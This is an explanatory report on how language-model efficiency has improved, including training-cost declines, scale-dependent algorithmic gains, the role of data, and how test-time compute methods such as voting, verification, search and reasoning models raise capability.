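| Broad knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| Recall of facts (SimpleQA Verified) | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |

V4.1-Flash uses a third as many parameters per token as V4-Pro when generating text, but it took almost half as much compute to train because it trained on more text. DeepSeek calls its performance "fully on par" with the earlier models, which is generous, since V4-Pro scored higher on 12 of the 16 text benchmarks, though often by a small margin. V4.1-Flash did better on three of the five programming and mathematics tests, and it was best at predicting DeepSeek's own internal documents and code.

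The largest gap is in factual recall, where V4-Pro is 13 points ahead. After post-training, V4.1-Flash also trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. However, DeepSeek reports that it matches leading closed models on several tests of everyday programming and office work. These results fit the earlier evidence that models of a given size have improved much more in reasoning than in factual recall.

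### What happened to the cost of GPT-2

Progress is easier to see in small models, because hobbyists can retrain them and publish every detail. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, matched its average score on 22 benchmarks for about $73 with a program called nanochat, which took three hours on eight H100 chips. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5x a year.

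In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits a combination of better hardware, software, algorithms and data. Byrnes roughly splits the gain into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from software engineering and 8x from better data. These figures multiply to 600x, but they are guesses, not measurements. If they are about right, everything except hardware contributed 100x, or 1.9x a year, and learning algorithms alone about 1.26x a year.

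A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun holds two of these factors, hardware and data, constant. Contestants train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as they can, using the same eight H100 chips and the same dataset. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025. By June 2026 the record was 77 seconds, according to a post on the link-sharing site Backlist. That is a 35-fold improvement in about two years, but most of it came before January 2025. After that, the pace was about 1.8x a year.

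Faster code probably explains only a small part of the 35x. Large training runs typically achieve about 40% of a chip's theoretical speed. If the original program did about as well, perfect engineering could have made it only 2.5x faster, though low-precision arithmetic could have added some further speed. The rest must have come from reaching the same loss with fewer operations. Josephson found something similar with a GPT-2-style model of 165 million parameters, where three standard techniques (a way to keep signals within a stable range, a better encoding of word order and a version of attention that moves less data) together gave a gain equivalent to 3.5x more compute.

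It is unclear how much of this applies to large models. Some speedrun tricks work only for a tiny model and a fixed target. But DeepSeek now uses the Muon optimizer, which came out of the speedrun, to train its largest models.

### Byrnes's sceptical reading and the replies

Byrnes argues that the popular figures of 3x or 4x a year mix several kinds of improvement, only some of which can continue indefinitely.

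| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | experts, optimisers | probably under 10x since 2018, beyond the Transformer itself and well-chosen settings |
| Long texts | smaller caches | very important, but no figure |
| Engineering | low precision, speculative decoding | perhaps 3x to 20x on a given set-up, depending on how crude it was at first |
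| Data | filtering, expert-written examples, distillation | important, but no general figure |
| New abilities | reasoning, images, use of tools | not measurable as efficiency |

The figure of 10x comes from adding up known techniques. Byrnes allows 2x to 3x for mixture-of-experts designs, at most 1.5x for five smaller changes that researchers have tested, and another 2x for everything they have not. Spread over eight years, this is about 30% a year. (How the larger historical gains divide among individual innovations is a separate question, which depends on the scale of training.)

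By contrast, Amodei's guess of 4x a year would compound to 16,000x over seven years. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster runs at 40% of its theoretical speed instead of 60%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but the work only let it make full use of chips it had already counted as hardware growth.

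Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that Amodei was estimating the current rate, not an average since 2018. Another listed more than a dozen methods in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the tests behind Byrnes's estimate had not covered. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training language models, first put the gain from learning algorithms at 3x to 5x and raised it to 10x after such comments.

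The same critic thought Byrnes had overestimated the gains from engineering. Large training runs reached 30% of theoretical speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in 2022–2024, so engineers have mostly kept up with the difficulty of using larger clusters. These figures strengthen Byrnes's argument about ceilings. If the stock of chips were frozen, engineers could stop adapting to ever larger clusters, but better use of the same chips could make a run at 40% of theoretical speed at most 2.5x faster.

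The critic also compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two public families from 2023 with about a tenth of their training compute, apparently without distillation or synthetic data. The critic took this as evidence of large gains from unpublished DeepMind methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain the gap equally well.

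Another commenter objected to the last row of the table. Reinforcement learning lets a small model solve problems that much larger models once could not, which is a gain in efficiency by the usual definition. Byrnes does not deny that these improvements matter, so the dispute is partly about labels, but it affects any forecast for a world without new chips. Byrnes's figure of 30% a year covers only the core learning algorithm. Total progress on a fixed stock of chips could be much faster as long as better data and new kinds of post-training keep helping.

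## Would efficiency gains continue if training runs stopped growing?

Byrnes adds up the gains from known techniques and gets an efficiency improvement of about 30% a year, while statistical estimates put progress at 3x a year or more. Both could be roughly right if some techniques save more compute in larger training runs. In that case, part of the measured algorithmic progress comes from the growth of training runs and would end if the runs stopped growing.

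### Parallel and steeper scaling curves

The compute-equivalent gain of an innovation is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match its benefit. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the part of a model's loss above its minimum possible value falls along a straight line as compute rises. Some innovations move this line sideways without changing its slope, so their gain is the same in runs of any size. A scale-dependent innovation makes the line steeper, so its gain grows with the size of the run.

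Suppose the old method's loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.067), the new method's falls as C^(−0.093), and the two are equally good at C₀ = 10^15 FLOP. To match a run of the new method with compute C, the old method needs C₀ × (C/C₀)^(0.093/0.067). Dividing this by C gives the gain:

G(C) = (C/C₀)^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ (C/C₀)^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

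| Compute of the new method's run | Gain if the curves are parallel (3x assumed) | Gain if the new curve is steeper |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 3x | 2.4x |
| 10^18 FLOP | 3x | 15x |
| 10^20 FLOP | 3x | 87x |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3x | 520x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3x | 3,100x |

The last column rises as training runs grow, even if nobody invents anything new. Someone who compared each year's largest model with the old method would therefore record rapid algorithmic progress, although only the size of the training runs had changed. If runs stopped growing at 10^22 FLOP, developers would keep the 520x gain but miss the further sixfold gain available at 10^24 FLOP. They could still benefit from new discoveries, by however much compute each one saves at 10^22 FLOP.

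### Taking a modern model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the exponents used in this example while trying to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 baseline implies for 2012 to 2023. The paper's latest revision accounts for a 3,360-fold gain. An earlier version, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, gave 6,930-fold, and commentators still quote figures from it.

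They began with ablations. In each one, they replaced a single component of a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters with an older equivalent, then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from rescaling signals before each step within a layer instead of after it. The Adam optimiser gave 1.67x compared with a simpler predecessor, a better encoding of word order gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave 1.17x. Changing the schedule for shrinking the optimiser's steps during training made a difference of less than 5%.

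These gains did not multiply. If they had, undoing four of the changes together would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. For the whole path from the older LSTM design to the modern Transformer, the product of the individual gains is 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern model suit one another, so an old part performs worse in a modern model than it did in its original design. If they are right, estimates like Byrnes's, which come from multiplying separately measured gains, may be too high.

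Some improvements are hard to test in tiny models, so the estimates for these come from other studies: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3x for better data and about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9x, these give a total of 76x, but the historical gain is still 290 times larger.

### Two changes that account for most of the gain

The LSTM was a leading design for language models before the Transformer. It reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, adjusting the optimiser's step size for each family. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach the better loss of 4.4. A Transformer without the later refinements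 had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so the changes since 2017 made little difference to how quickly loss falls as compute grows.

The second scale-dependent change Gundlach and colleagues identified was the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data. It replaced Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most additional compute on larger models. The two rules give similar results at the small scales where Kaplan and colleagues tested theirs, but the older rule wastes more compute as runs grow. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule gave a 3.7x efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and would give about 46x at 10^25.

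They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023, though the largest models used far more. The table gives each change's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer sized by the older rule | 352x | 72% |
| From the older rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 16% |
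| All other changes, including 2x for mixture-of-experts designs | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations would have improved efficiency only about 20-fold over the whole period.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. If a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers is trained with compute that grows at the historical rate, their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to ordinary Transformers, because their advantage over ordinary Transformers is assumed to be 2x at every scale.

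### How far to trust the extrapolation

The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia chips of a type introduced in 2017, and no model had more than 30 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusion about 2023 extends the curves by a factor of more than 100,000. The curves fit the data closely, but extending them that far turns a small error in slope into a very large one in the result. The total of 3,360x would fall to 485x if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860x if it were 25% larger. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the total.

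The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs. But the models read passages of only 128 tokens, which may have held back the Transformers. Kaplan and colleagues found that Transformers scale better partly because they make good use of long texts. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one.

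The flat 2x for mixture-of-experts designs is probably too low. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the advantage of these designs grows with compute. They predicted a gain of over 7x at 10^22 FLOP. To test this, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It matched an ordinary 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same trillion tokens. Replacing 2x with 7x in the reconstruction would explain more of the historical gain, raising the total to about 12,000x, but would also raise the share that depends on large runs to 97%.

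### The same techniques in two sizes of model

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations into two groups. Compute-independent advances help at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help mostly in large training runs and may do harm in small ones. From published results, the paper estimates gains of 20x to 50x for the Transformer and 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts designs, and it classes both as compute-dependent. Rotary encoding of word order and layer normalisation (which keeps signals within a stable range) are compute-independent, and each brought a gain of about 1.7x.

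They then tested several techniques in GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 training steps, about a twelfth of the usual number for this type of model. A figure below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Classification | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (a smaller cache) | dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
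| Sparse attention (each token looks at fewer others) | dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention (a version of attention that moves less data) | independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that compute-independent techniques would keep language models improving if compute were frozen. Their results make this less certain, because the combined gain from these techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, little of the gain would be left at the scale of a frontier model. The paper reports a combined gain of 3.48x for a model with about 50 million parameters, although Josephson, a co-author, reported that figure for a model with 165 million.

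However, a comparison of only two model sizes is limited evidence. The compute-dependent techniques came close to the break-even score of 1 in the larger model but never exceeded it, so the experiment did not show the benefit that defines them. The results also seem inconsistent in places. For example, sparse attention scored below 1 in the larger model even though it reached a lower loss than the unmodified version.

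The literature review is therefore the stronger part of the study, and it agrees with Gundlach and colleagues that the largest gains came from a few changes that work best at scale. Josephson guesses that such changes account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. We can't infer from this how many more remain to be found, or how much other progress is possible in the meantime.

### Better data as a rival explanation

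Both studies compare models by loss on a fixed set of text, so they provide little evidence about improvements in the training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that these improvements matter more than new algorithms. The Chinese model Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2, but performs far better. Millidge attributes this mostly to data chosen or created to teach the skills that benchmarks measure, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Millidge acknowledges that the argument is based on experience rather than detailed evidence.

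In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Han published *pretraining progress is mostly data*, which describes an experiment on this question. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a publicly documented training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data was equivalent to using 12x as much compute, while replacing the recipe was equivalent to using 3.7x as much.

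Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains most of the variation in scores. But the two gains would multiply to 44x, while the reported joint improvement of 1.57x a year compounds to only about 15x over six years. As in the ablations, the separate gains seem to overstate the combined one. The result also depends on which dataset represents each year. The 2020 collection, which added legal opinions, scientific papers and computer code, did worse than the 2019 one on these benchmarks, perhaps because the benchmarks mostly test ordinary English.

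A 12x gain from data in small models may not carry over to large ones. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, but large models can learn something from almost any text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) trained models on a random sample of web pages and on five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped when compute was scarce. With enough compute, the larger models did best on the unfiltered text, because filtering had left them with less to learn from. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal and colleagues, 2024) had found the same reversal in models trained on images and captions.

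The gain from filtering also depends on scale, but it shrinks as runs grow, so filtering matters less at the frontier, though it still has some value. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text could become the best choice at about 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times the compute of the Grok 4 run. If training runs stopped growing well short of that, developers could keep using better filters, but they can gain only so much by selecting from a fixed stock of text.

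Filtering is only one way to improve data, and neither experiment covers expert-written examples or practice environments for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI observes that capabilities rose during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress comes mainly from applying old innovations in ever larger runs. Better data and reinforcement learning are more likely causes.

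Even so, reinforcement learning may have needed large models to work at first. A model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward the success, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites evidence that small models stop improving at a much lower level of performance. No one has measured well how the benefit of reinforcement learning changes with scale. Plausibly, scale made the technique possible, and developers could then improve it in models of roughly the same size.

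### Looking for methods that suit a fixed budget

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two simple models of how capability C depends on algorithmic quality A and training compute T, and they lead to very different answers. In the usual model, C = A × T, so better algorithms raise capability without limit even if training compute stays fixed. In an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, so once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² until training compute grows. Real progress presumably lies between the two.

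They also argue that the past may be a poor guide, because researchers at the leading companies expected their training runs to grow. Those researchers looked for methods that would work well in larger runs and had little reason to look for the methods that work best at a fixed size. If compute stopped growing, they could look for those methods instead, as many academic groups with small budgets already do. The argument is reasonable, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

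Forethought also raises the possibility that each increase in scale makes new methods worth using. Researchers have had much less time to explore the methods that suit today's largest runs than those that suit small ones. If runs stopped growing now, researchers could therefore still have many improvements to find, even if progress at 10^18 FLOP has been slow. By the same reasoning, these improvements would gradually run out if no larger runs followed.

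Researchers are still finding methods that save more compute as training runs grow. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) begin training with a shallow network and add layers partway through, on the theory that networks learn simple patterns first and need depth later. Compared with a separately tuned standard Transformer, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. They checked the second figure by training a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of any run used to fit the curve, and its loss matched their prediction. They project a gain of 2.7x at 10^25 FLOP.

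That projection still spans a factor of about 8,000, but the experiments are much larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues. The results also show how a scale-dependent innovation could help if training runs stopped growing. A company that could never train beyond 10^25 FLOP would still get the full 2.7x gain by adopting the method, though only once.

### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

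A few results show directly how much models improved while training compute stayed the same. The first row below takes the 20x gain reconstructed by Gundlach and colleagues and spreads it over eleven years. The last row comes from Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models that took about equal compute to train, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025.

| Training compute | Period | Gain per year | What it includes |
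|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 2012–2023 | about 1.3x | model design and training methods |
| 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | about 1.6x | public training recipes and filtered web text |
| about 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 2020–2025 | 2x to 5x | everything, including post-training and possibly distillation |

The rate rises down the table, as expected if gains depend on scale, but each row also counts more kinds of improvement than the one above. The last row compares only one pair of models on one benchmark, and part of the gain it shows may come from distillation. The results suggest that efficiency would keep improving if training runs stopped growing, but that architecture and training methods alone would deliver less than 3x a year. Faster progress would have to come from better data and post-training, and how much those gains depend on scale is largely unknown.

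Millidge proposes an experiment that could settle much of this by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han did this on a small scale. A decisive version would test every combination at several compute levels up to at least 10^22 FLOP, tune each one separately, include post-training and measure a wide range of abilities. If scale dependence explains most past progress, the advantage of new recipes over old ones should grow steadily with compute, while successive recent recipes should differ little at any one compute level. If data matters more, the newer datasets should keep most of their advantage in the largest runs. The most encouraging result for progress without more chips would be that each year's recipe and data clearly outperform the previous year's in the largest runs.

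Training all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven datasets at 10^22 FLOP each would take about two weeks on 1,000 H100 chips running at the typical 40% of their theoretical speed, not counting tuning and post-training. That is expensive for a university but trivial for a leading AI company. Each run would still be 50,000 times smaller than Grok 4's, so it would be worth repeating the oldest and newest recipes on both the oldest and newest data at 10^24 FLOP per run. Those four runs would occupy the same chips for nearly four months.

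## How does more computing per question make a model more capable?

A developer that cannot train a larger model can still have its existing model use more computing on each question. The model can use this extra test-time compute to reason at greater length, make more attempts, or check and revise its answers. These methods help little with questions the model has almost no chance of solving, and several of them also require a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

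### Why writing out the steps helps

In a Transformer, each layer can build only on the results of the layers before it. A model with 40 layers that answers immediately has 40 stages to work out the answer, however hard the question is. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it runs through its layers 1,000 more times, and each pass can use what the earlier passes wrote. The text holds intermediate results, as paper does for a person doing long multiplication.

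Some problems require step-by-step work because each step depends on the result of the last, such as tracking five cups through a long series of rearrangements. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on this kind of task and two others with a similar structure. The models needed a great many layers or failed when they didn't write out intermediate steps, but a few layers were enough when they did. Li and colleagues also proved that a Transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve.

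How much a model gains from reasoning in steps depends on how many it can take. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow any process with a fixed set of states, such as the positions of cups being shuffled. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a manageable problem. These theorems concern what a network could do with ideal parameters. Training may not find those parameters, and the reasoning might be too long to be practical.

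Experiments with large models fit the theory. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested models on 3,000 puzzles, each of which gave the results of several trials and asked which two of up to 16 variables determined the outcome. When a model had to answer immediately, its accuracy soon collapsed as the number of variables grew. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, stayed almost perfect, and its written reasoning grew in proportion to the number of variables and trials. An ordinary model that wrote out its steps did well on most puzzles but got worse on those where the outcome depended on whether the two variables matched. Good training therefore seems to matter as well as the length of the reasoning.

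### The chance of at least one success

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so a model can give a different answer each time it tries a question. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1%, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
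|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 460 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

If each independent attempt at a problem has a small probability p of success, about 1/p attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 4.6/p attempts give a 99% chance. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would therefore need about 46,000 attempts for a 99% chance of solving the problem.

On a benchmark, p differs from question to question, so putting the average into the formula greatly overestimates how many questions the model will solve with repeated attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a DeepSeek model try to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each, about 30% with five and 56% with 250. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of success on every bug, five attempts would have fixed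 58% and 250 would have fixed practically all of them. The model evidently found some bugs fairly easy and had almost no chance with others.

Even so, 56% was well above 43%, the best single-attempt score at the time. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same software, for less than a third of the price.

Repeated attempts can turn a negligible success rate into a noticeable one. On programming-contest problems, the success rate of Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% with one attempt per problem to 7.1% with 10,000. However, eight models from the Pythia family solved none even with 10,000 attempts, probably because they had seen less code in training.

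### When voting picks the wrong answer

These success rates count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but in practice someone has to find the right one. With Llama-3-8B on competition mathematics, Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they picked the answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score solutions, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

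Majority voting returns the most common final answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of votes grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model is most likely to give. If there are only two possible answers, a vote of 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time when the model is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when the model is right 40% of the time. With more possible answers, the correct one doesn't need a majority. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer that comes up in 20% of attempts can win if the wrong attempts all disagree with one another.

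Voting works worst when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Compared with a single attempt, voting among 64 attempts lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because on a few questions the chance of a correct answer rose by as much as 66 or 70 percentage points.

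Strong agreement between attempts did not reliably indicate a correct answer either. Among the questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was right only 53% of the time for the first model and 29% for the second, compared with 25% for guessing. These models are small and weak, and larger ones make fewer of these mistakes. But *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports the same general pattern, in which voting helps on easy questions and has no effect or does some harm on hard ones.

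Making a model's attempts at a question more varied can make a vote among them less accurate. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that variety helps if a checker can recognise a single correct attempt, but a vote needs the attempts to concentrate on the right answer.

### What a checker has to get right

In some fields, answers can be checked almost perfectly. If a model writes a mathematical proof in the formal language Lean, a program can verify every step, so one valid proof among a million failures is enough. A checker that sometimes rejects correct work only increases the compute needed, whereas one that accepts wrong work limits how reliable the results can be, however much compute is used.

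Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p, and wrong but passes the check with probability q. If the model keeps trying until an attempt passes, the result is correct with probability p / (p + q), regardless of how many attempts it is allowed. If 10% of attempts are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass, the final answer is right two-thirds of the time. More attempts therefore cannot bring this model up to the level of a stronger one that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt.

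*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) took models' solutions to short programming tasks that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and ran them through a much more thorough set. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with infinite attempts.

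When wrong programs were assumed to do some damage, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free compute, and it could be zero for a weak model. If a model has failed a task many times, the task is probably hard for it, so a program that finally passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. These results come from simple tasks with sparse tests, and better tests would make more attempts worthwhile.

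### Searching and revising

A checker that can judge unfinished work lets a model drop a bad approach early. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tried this on high-school competition mathematics with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained a second model to estimate, after each step, how likely the solution was to end in the right answer. To train it, they had PaLM 2 complete unfinished solutions and recorded how often the result was correct.

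They compared three ways to use these scores:

- **Best-of-N** writes N complete solutions and picks the answer with the best scores.
- **Beam search** with 16 candidates writes 16 versions of the first step, keeps the four with the highest scores, continues each in four different ways and repeats the process until the solutions are complete.
- **Lookahead search** also writes a few steps beyond each candidate before scoring it, which makes the scores more accurate but uses more compute.

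Beam search did best on small budgets, but often fell behind best-of-N on large ones. Lookahead search, the most elaborate method, was generally the worst for the same compute. This is probably because an intensive search finds solutions that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Some of the chosen solutions ended in pointless repetition, and others were only one or two steps long. More beam search reduced accuracy on easy questions. It helped on fairly hard questions, but no method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

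A model can also revise its own answer. Models of that period rarely improved their answers when simply asked to correct them, so Snell and colleagues trained PaLM 2 on series of wrong answers followed by a correct one. Its accuracy rose with each revision, although it also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. They therefore used a vote or the scorer to choose among all the versions. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easy questions, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts, presumably because the first approach was more often entirely wrong.

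Snell and colleagues found that choosing the best method for each level of question difficulty gave about the same accuracy as best-of-N while using up to four times less compute. But they estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 attempts and did not count the compute those attempts used, so the saving in practice would be smaller.

When a model can use tools, it can revise its answer using information that it could not get by rereading. A programming agent, for example, can run its code, read the error message and fix the line that failed. Each attempt in the SWE-bench experiment was a whole session of this kind, in which the model used software tools to find and edit the relevant files. Such attempts take more computing because the model has to process a growing record of what it has done, but each is more likely to succeed than an attempt without tools.

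The choice between longer reasoning and more attempts also affects how long a user waits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that one long chain of reasoning used tokens more efficiently than a vote among shorter ones. But the vote could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster, because a chip can work on many attempts at once, while a single chain must produce its tokens one after another.

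### From repeated attempts to reasoning models

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reported that voting raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 26.5% to 42.0% on competition mathematics, though the benefit of further votes soon levelled off. The studies by Brown and colleagues (July 2024) and Snell and colleagues (August 2024) treated test-time compute as something developers could scale up systematically, as they had done with training compute.

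In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length, and it learned to detect mistakes, break down difficult steps and try another approach when one failed. The model now did much of the searching and revising that researchers had previously organised from outside the model, all within a single chain of text.

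OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of test-time compute. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Voting among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scorer to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. On GPQA Diamond, voting among 64 attempts raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and the score on the biology questions fell slightly.

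Finding the right attempt remained difficult. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many programs for each problem and chose which to submit using public tests, tests it had written itself and a trained scorer. It scored 213 points, compared with 156 when submissions were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. Its attempts therefore included many more correct programs than it could pick out.

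Other developers soon followed. DeepSeek-R1 performed similarly to o1 in January 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month later, could answer directly or after "extended thinking" with an adjustable limit. By 2026, developers were designing models for agents that reason, use tools and revise their work for hours.

### How much pretraining the first reasoning models were worth

Early reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models they came from, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, it estimated how much extra pretraining would have brought the same improvement. It first fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. It then used the curve to estimate the compute at which an ordinary GPT model should match o1, and divided this by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's probable starting point. On the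 GPQA Diamond benchmark, matching o1 would have taken about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute.

Epoch AI repeated the calculation for other pairs of models and for two mathematics benchmarks. The results ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. At least on these benchmarks, that matches or exceeds the gain from most of the single innovations in model design discussed earlier.

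Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so its gain over its predecessor can be split between training and longer thinking. Each contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a total gain of 10x would be roughly 3x from training multiplied by 3x from longer thinking. The split is imprecise because even without extended thinking, the model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor. Extended thinking multiplied that length by another 10 to 20. The full gain therefore took roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer as the older model used. The compute-equivalent gain leaves out these extra tokens because it counts only training.

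The benefit varied a lot between tasks. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, including a test of creative writing and GeoBench, in which a model has to work out where someone took a photograph. On most of the others, scores rose by more than five percentage points. The largest gains came in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Benchmarks mostly contain questions with clear answers, so they probably make reasoning look more widely useful than it is.

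The 10x figure is a rough estimate because it relies on few models and on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Epoch AI also notes that the fitted curve includes some ordinary algorithmic progress. This makes extra pretraining look more effective than it is, so the true gain from reasoning could be larger.

### Trading training compute for test-time compute

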